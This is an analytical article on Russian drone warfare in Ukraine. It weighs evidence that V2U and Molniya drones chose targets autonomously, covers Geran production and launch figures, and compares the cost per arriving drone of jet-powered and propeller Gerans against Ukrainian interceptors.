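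Another addition could let a Geran choose a target without machine vision. Levytska reports that Russia has begun fitting Shahed-type drones with a passive radar seeker, which detects emissions from Ukrainian radars and air defence systems so that the drone can strike them. Crews might send such a drone to one known radar, or to an area where it attacks whichever radar is transmitting, and the components don't show which method they use. In the second case the drone would be selecting its own target, with a technique much older than neural networks.

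### Bondar's case that the V2U is fully autonomous

The stronger evidence against Bendett's May 2025 statement that Russian drones were not autonomous concerns two smaller types. One is the V2U, a propeller-driven attack drone with a warhead of up to three kilograms and a range of roughly 40 to 60 kilometres. On 9 June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence reported that Russian forces were using it towards Sumy and that it could search for and select targets by itself, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Defense intelligence publishes data on new Russian strike UAV with AI*.

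Kateryna Bondar built on this in her April 2026 study for CSIS, which concludes that Russia has "likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat". Her first evidence is that V2Us from October and November 2025 had no modem or other external link, so nobody could have approved a target during those flights. V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July had contained LTE modems, so an operator might have reached them over a mobile network.

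A drone can fly to coordinates without a link, as the first Gerans did, but Bondar argues that the V2U does more. It carries a camera and a Jetson Orin computer, which reportedly runs YOLOv5, a widely available neural network that finds objects in an image. She also describes an incident in May 2025 in which seven of the drones reportedly left their planned route after detecting a cluster of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then made a coordinated attack. Bondar suggests that the drones keep track of each other by distinctive markings painted on their wings, which would make them a swarm in the strict sense, though she says this is an inference.

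Bondar's best evidence about behaviour and her best evidence about hardware come from different months. The seven drones attacked in May, and V2Us still had modems in June and July, so an operator could have seen the vehicles on video and ordered the group to circle. An operator could not have done this with the drones that lacked modems, but Bondar describes no comparable incident involving them. Her "likely" is therefore the right word, and it fits the V2U of late 2025 better than that of May.

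Bondar does not accept all such claims. In the same study, she doubts that a Lancet steered itself in a publicised strike on a Ukrainian sea drone, because Ukrainian specialists thought the Lancet flew as if a human were piloting it. She also found no sign that the manufacturer Kronshtadt had ever fielded the swarms it advertised.

If the seven drones acted without an operator, Bendett's statement was already wrong about one type of drone in the month he made it. But military intelligence did not publish its findings on the V2U until June, and the modem evidence leaves it uncertain whether the drones in the May incident had an operator. The later V2Us are harder to reconcile with his December 2025 account of limited autonomy under human oversight, because no one can oversee a drone's choice of target without a link to it.

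### The Molniya strike in Zaporizhzhia

The Molniya is a crude fixed-wing drone made of foam and plywood. According to Bondar's study, the ordinary version has a simple target lock that follows a moving shape picked by an operator, without classifying it. Ukrainian interceptor drones brought down AI-equipped Molniyas near Zaporizhzhia for the first time in late June 2026, according to sUAS News' *Ukraine’s Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped “Molniya” Drones for the First Time* (2026). On 3 July, Zakharchenko (2026), in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia*, reported them in large numbers and warned that conventional drone detectors might miss them.

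On 6 July a group of about six drones flew at the city. People had directed one of them to a particular petrol station. Ukrainian investigators believe that on the final approach its software chose the station's propane tanks as the target, having been trained to recognise them. The Insider reports that the drone failed to get around a building beside the station and exploded nearby without reaching the tanks. The blast killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

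The investigators had a kind of evidence that is missing for the Lancet. The drones carried cameras but no antennas for an operator's commands, and nobody detected a radio signal from the group. According to Meduza, Ukrainian officials said the Jetson Orin in the drone that struck the city was unencrypted. Experts could therefore view the terrain pictures it used for navigation and read its code, which showed the classes of object it had learned to recognise and attack.

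Most of this still depends on what Ukrainian officials say. They showed *New York Times* reporters the wreckage of two other drones from the attack, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs of recovered hardware that the module was its own. The newspaper did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The code is also clearer evidence of what the software could attack than of what the drone was aiming at when it hit the building. Even so, a missing antenna, radio silence and a stored list of target classes together are much stronger evidence than a processor alone.

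The strike came 14 months after Bendett's statement, so it doesn't prove him wrong about the drones of May 2025, but it does show that his statement was soon out of date. Bondar called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. Her April study had already mentioned civilian casualties from the V2U, so she presumably meant to stress "documented".

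As far as the evidence shows, these three people died because the software failed to steer the drone past a building, not because it mistook them for a target. A drone on a preset route could also have hit the building. An operator with a working video link might have seen the wall or the people and turned the drone away.

How much the drone decided depends on how narrowly one defines the target. A person had already chosen to attack a petrol station in a city, and the software chose to hit its tanks. Because no one approved the tanks as the target, the strike barely meets the usual test for full autonomy. Beskrestnov said in a September interview that crews can give these drones a much looser instruction, to fly in a given direction and attack the first warehouse that looks like a given example. A crew that did so would not know which building it had attacked or who was inside.

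## What mass production changed

Russia went into the 2022 invasion with about 2,000 drones, according to official Russian publications that Bendett cited at the CSIS event in May 2025. A few large defence companies had developed them slowly, favouring expensive aircraft meant to fly many missions. By 2024, he estimated, Russia was probably using up to four million drones a year, including many small ones that pilots fly using video goggles. Comparing the two figures somewhat overstates the growth, because the first counts a fleet that mostly returned from its missions and the second counts the drones used up in a year. But the comparison does show that the military now wants expendable drones.

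Bendett also said the cycle of research, development and testing had shrunk from years to weeks, or several months at most. He linked this partly to volunteers and start-ups, known in Russia as the "People's VPK" after the abbreviation for the military-industrial complex. However, volunteers did not develop the Lancet or the Geran.

### From Iranian imports to two Russian factories

Iran delivered its first Shaheds in mid-August 2022, according to CSIS's history of the Geran. Around November, a Russian delegation went to Iran to finalise a $1.75 billion deal to produce the drones in Russia. *Alabuga's Production Rate of Shahed 136 Drones* (Albright, Anokhin and Faragasso, 2024) dates the contract to early 2023 and says it covered 6,000 drones by September 2025. That is about $290,000 per drone, far more than a Geran costs today, but Russia was also buying the means to keep making them.

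Geran production began at Alabuga, a special economic zone in Tatarstan that had once tried to attract Western companies. Workers there first assembled Iranian components, then began making more of the drone themselves. CSIS's *A Closer Look at the Yelabuga UAV Factory* (2026) uses satellite images to track the site's growth from two unfinished buildings in late 2021 to as many as 116 buildings by early 2026, with finished housing for about 20,000 workers. China has reportedly provided parts and machine tools, and North Korea up to 12,000 workers.

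In 2023 the Kupol plant in Izhevsk, part of the state arms manufacturer Almaz-Antey, opened a second line. Its version, the Garpiya, uses a Chinese copy of the German engine design that Iran had also copied. Most parts of the two engines are interchangeable, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Ramps Up Production of Shahed Drone Clones at New Izhevsk Facility*. CSIS finds the Izhevsk drones better made than the more improvised Alabuga drones. Alabuga's engineers tested additions in combat, made the successful ones standard and dropped the rest. CSIS says this cycle took weeks rather than years, which agrees with Bendett.

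The price per drone also fell, from roughly $200,000 in 2022 to about $70,000 by 2025, according to the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance (2026). Bendett quoted $20,000 to $70,000, depending on the version. CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes* used a figure of $35,000. It reported that Russia was saving money by using Chinese components and African labourers, and that one drone Ukrainians brought down had an engine with no starter.

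### Counting drones and decoys

Launches are easier to count than production because the Ukrainian Air Force publishes daily figures. These figures cover only the drones it detects, and since summer 2024 they have included decoys, which Russia sends mainly to draw fire. *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) separates decoys from strike drones for all of 2025, using official figures from September onwards and Anokhin's own estimates before that. *Monthly Analysis Of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine* (Institute for Science and International Security) does the same for April 2026. *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (Owl Insight, 2026) adds up the Air Force's figures for night attacks in November 2026.

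| Period | Estimated output | Launched | Strike drones among them | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April–December 2023 | 256 a month | about 2,900 | nearly all | Albright and colleagues |
| January–August 2024 | 444 a month | about 3,550 | nearly all until July | Albright and colleagues |
| September 2024 | – | over 1,000 | unknown | Militarnyi |
| March 2025 | – | 4,198 | about 2,480 | Anokhin |
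| All of 2025 | – | 54,538 | about 32,200 | Anokhin |
| April 2026 | – | 6,583 | 4,335 | Institute for Science and International Security |
| November 2026, nights only | – | 6,421 | unknown | Owl Insight |

Albright and colleagues estimated Alabuga's output from the number of drones launched, assuming that Russia fires everything Alabuga makes. Their estimates are therefore not independent of the launch figures. They also attributed to Alabuga every drone that had not come from Iran, although Izhevsk was already producing its own.

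Decoys also make it harder to tell how many strike drones Russia produces. Militarnyi reports that launches rose fourfold between September 2024 and March 2025, and infers that each factory at least doubled its output. But Anokhin estimates that about 1,700 of the drones launched that March were decoys, so the number of strike drones may have grown much less. The reported output of more than 5,500 drones a month at Alabuga, which CSIS repeats in its satellite study, may also include decoys. Russia was launching about that many drones a month in late 2025, but only 3,000 to 3,400 of them were strike drones.

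Anokhin found that launches had levelled off at about 5,340 a month from the summer of 2025. He suggested that production had reached a ceiling or parts were short, and that the need for trained operators might also be holding numbers down, now that more Gerans carried cameras and modems. By November 2026, Russia was changing the type of drone more than the number. That month's total was only a fifth higher than the 2025 level, though it leaves out daytime attacks.

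Figures for the Lancet are much scarcer. In August 2024, Ukraine's commander-in-chief published a combined total of 13,315 Shaheds and Lancets launched since the invasion. Albright and colleagues subtracted their own Shahed count and estimated that Russia had launched about 6,550 Lancets, or roughly 220 a month, and that Ukraine had intercepted about 45 percent of them. Any error in the Shahed count would cause an equal error in the Lancet total.

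### Lancets behind the front and Gerans over the cities

Small drones fill the area up to 10 or 15 kilometres from the line of contact, and Bendett said they had made it extremely difficult for either army to mass its forces there. The Lancet threatens howitzers, radars and supply vehicles much farther back. In June 2023 he told Reuters that the defence ministry was encouraging higher production as a cheap way to hit the Western equipment Ukraine had received for its counteroffensive (Hunder, 2023, *Cheap Russian drone a menace to Ukrainian troops and equipment*). A Leopard 2 tank costs several million dollars, while Bendett put the price of a Lancet at about three million roubles, then around $35,000. Because each Lancet destroys itself, he said, it was viable only if the price stayed in the tens of thousands of dollars.

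The Geran relies on numbers as well as accuracy. Russia launched an average of 14 Gerans per attack from April to September 2023, according to Albright and colleagues. On 9 July 2025 it launched 728 drones in a single raid, and its largest attacks now involve 600 to 1,000 in a night (Aris 2026, *Russia builds 3,000 jet-powered Geran-4 drones a month to outrun Ukraine's interceptors*). Defenders have to deal with every drone, including decoys, and each shot leaves them less ammunition to use against the missiles that often arrive in the same attack. Anokhin thinks wearing down air defence matters more to Russia than what the drones hit.

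Anokhin's figures support his argument. The share of drones that get through usually falls during large raids, whereas it should rise if those raids simply overwhelmed the defences. On the night of 26 December 2025, Russia launched 519 drones and Anokhin counted 25 hits, under 5 percent. In some attacks with 100 to 200 drones, the rate reached 40 to 50 percent. Distance explains part of the difference, since many smaller attacks strike places near the front or the border, where defenders have less time to react. His hit counts also need some caution, because hits and interceptions add up exactly to launches in every month of 2025, with no separate count of drones that got past the defences and then missed.

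At this scale, even a low hit rate produces many hits. Anokhin counts 7,263 in 2025, about 20 a day. CSIS's *The Geography of Coercion* finds that reported damage rose sharply between 2023 and early 2026 and was concentrated in front-line and southern regions, large cities, and areas with ports, industry and power facilities. Myronyshena (2026) reports in *Russia could launch 6,500 jet-powered Shahed-type drones at Ukraine in November* that Russian strikes on energy sites cut power in six regions on 16 November 2026. Russia has also used jet-powered drones against supermarkets, schools, medical facilities and data centres, according to Taradiuk (2026) in *Ukraine aims to produce up to 400 interceptor drones*.

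### Interceptor drones and Russia's jet engines

Bendett told the CSIS audience that every significant advantage in this war prompts a countermeasure. Ukraine countered the Geran with interceptor drones, small, fast aircraft adapted from racing drones. They made their first kill in May 2025, and by September they were bringing down 150 of the 800 drones in a single salvo, according to *Russia's New Cruise Missiles and the Rapid Iteration Trap*, a November 2026 commentary from the Royal United Services Institute. Meduza's *Putin claims that Ukraine has no 'antidote' to Russia's new jet-powered drones* (2026) explains that radar, microphones and cameras tracked the incoming drones, and software on the interceptor steered the final approach, so operators needed less skill. One well-known model, the Sting, cost $2,100, according to DroneXL (2026).

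Russia responded with faster drones. The propeller-driven Geran-2 flies at 150 to 180 kilometres an hour. The Geran-3, which the Russian military first received in early 2025, has a small Chinese jet engine that roughly doubles that speed. The Geran-4 can reach 500 kilometres an hour, and Russia first used it in combat in May 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia turns to 500-km/h Geran-4 jet drones to outrun Kyiv's cheap interceptors* (2026). In August, Ukrainian military intelligence estimated that Russia was making about 3,000 Geran-4s and Geran-5s a month, Aris reports. Russia launched only about 530 jet-powered drones that month, so either it was building up a reserve or the estimate was too high. It launched more than 2,730 in September, which makes a reserve more likely.

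In late September Zelensky said Ukraine was intercepting about 55 percent of Russia's jet-powered drones, compared with over 90 percent of ordinary Shaheds, according to Fratsyvir (2026), in *Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones, loitering munitions*. The gap had narrowed by the week of 22 to 28 November, when Ukraine shot down 871 of the 1,126 jet-powered drones Russia launched, or 77 percent, and stopped 91 percent of the other types, as h.ua's *Українські сили оборони знешкодили 83% російських БпЛА за тиждень 22–28 листопада* (2026) reports. Ukraine's prime minister, Serhii Koretskyi, had forecast up to 6,500 jet-powered drones for November, but a whole month at that week's pace would have brought only about 4,800.

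RUSI describes the jet-powered drones as the result of an industrial strategy that took years, rather than a triumph of quick adaptation. Ukrainian analysts had predicted them in early 2025, when Ukraine was still putting most of its effort into stopping propeller-driven drones. This qualifies Bendett's claim about speed but doesn't refute it. Russia could change an antenna or add a modem within weeks, but it needed well over a year to go from its first jet-powered Geran to thousands of launches a month. According to Ukrainian military intelligence, Russia still depends entirely on Chinese jet engines, so its own industry is only part of the explanation.

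### What each arriving drone costs

A successful strike costs Russia more than the price of one drone, because Russia also pays for the drones that Ukraine stops. The cost per drone that gets through is the unit cost divided by the share that get through. If a Geran costs $50,000 and Ukraine stops 80 percent, Russia spends $250,000 for each one that gets through.

The same calculation helps explain why Russia would pay for jet engines. Quwa's *Ukrainian Defence News* puts the price of a Geran-4 at a little over $100,000, about twice that of a Geran-2. The table uses $100,000 for the Geran-4 and $50,000 for the Geran-2, with the interception rates from September and late November 2026.

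| Drone and date | Share stopped | Cost per arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Propeller-driven Geran, September | 90% | $500,000 |
| Jet-powered Geran, September | 55% | about $222,000 |
| Propeller-driven Geran, late November | 91% | about $556,000 |
| Jet-powered Geran, late November | 77.4% | about $442,000 |

In September, the jet-powered drone cost less than half as much per arrival as the old Geran, despite its higher price. By late November, most of that advantage had gone. Because the jet-powered drone costs twice as much, it has to get through twice as often to match the old Geran's cost per arrival. If Ukraine can stop more than 82 percent of the jet-powered drones while still stopping 91 percent of the old Gerans, the old Geran becomes the cheaper way to reach a target.

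These results depend heavily on the prices. Meduza cites estimates that the new models cost several times as much as the old ones. At $200,000, a jet-powered drone would have had only a slight advantage in September and would have been a much worse buy by late November. The 91 percent figure also includes decoys, which Ukraine may stop at a different rate from armed Gerans. The Geran-4 can carry a smaller warhead than the Geran-2, so each one that gets through may do less damage.

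Beskrestnov has estimated that ordinary Shaheds stop making sense for Russia once Ukraine intercepts 70 to 80 percent of them. Russia has kept launching them even when Ukraine intercepts more than 90 percent. One explanation is that drones that never reach their targets still use up ammunition and keep defenders busy, a benefit his estimate leaves out.

### One hundred Lancets for three hits

The Lancet's results look much worse in an account from October 2026. Pavel Gubarev, a pro-Russian militant, wrote that a group in Russia's Sparta drone unit had launched about 100 Lancets over three months from mid-June and hit only three targets: a self-propelled gun, an infantry dugout and a kiosk (Safronov, 2026, *Russian Sparta Unit Used 100 Lancet UAVs, Hitting Only Three Targets*). Ukrainian air defence brought down most of the rest, and Russian troops destroyed some because their units had failed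 to coordinate. Bendett had already said in May 2025 that poor communication was leading both armies to shoot down their own drones.

At Bendett's 2023 price of about $35,000, the hundred Lancets cost $3.5 million, or roughly $1.2 million per hit. Gubarev gives a current price of 3 to 5.5 million roubles ($37,000 to $67,000), which puts the cost at $1.2 million to $2.2 million per hit. The Lancet still costs tens of thousands of dollars, as Bendett thought it needed to, but a low price does not help much when 97 out of 100 miss. Three hits on Leopard 2 tanks might have justified the expense, but hitting a gun, a dugout and a kiosk almost certainly did not.

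This account can't be taken as typical of the Lancet. It comes from one man, covers one group on one sector of the front, and was part of his attack on the group's commanders, whom he blamed for wasting drones without proper training. He said the launch crews had done their work competently. Albright and colleagues estimate that about 55 percent of Lancets got past Ukrainian defences up to August 2024, which would put the cost at only about $64,000 per arrival. That figure includes Lancets that got past the defences but missed, and it comes from before Ukraine had interceptor drones in large numbers. The true cost per hit in 2026 probably lies between the two, but the public figures don't allow a closer estimate.

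A hit may not put a gun out of action permanently. Safronov says one Lancet charge weighs about three kilograms, and a crew may be able to repair a howitzer after an explosion of that size. The drone's video can't show whether a gun that Russia calls "destroyed" ever fired again. Gubarev also says the Sparta commanders were reporting successes to their superiors while the drones were missing their targets.

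### What it costs to stop them

Intercepting one jet-powered Geran costs Ukraine between $2,000 and $4 million, depending on the weapon, according to *Ukraine's top war charity names only way to save* (Mukhina, 2026). Ukraine shot down 871 of them in the last full week of November, which would have cost about $1.7 million using only the cheapest method, or nearly $3.5 billion using only the most expensive missiles. The 1,126 jet-powered drones Russia launched that week cost it perhaps $113 million.

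The actual cost lies between those extremes, but they show how much Ukraine's spending depends on having a cheap interceptor that can catch a jet-powered drone. Ukraine could lose 20 Stings, at $2,100 each, for every Geran-2 they brought down and still spend less than Russia spent on the drone. A $4 million missile fired at a faster drone costs 40 times as much as its target, and such missiles are scarce. In early October Zelensky expected one new high-speed interceptor to reach production of about 400 by the end of the month, while four other types were still in testing. A shortage of engines, most of which Ukraine imports, was slowing the work.
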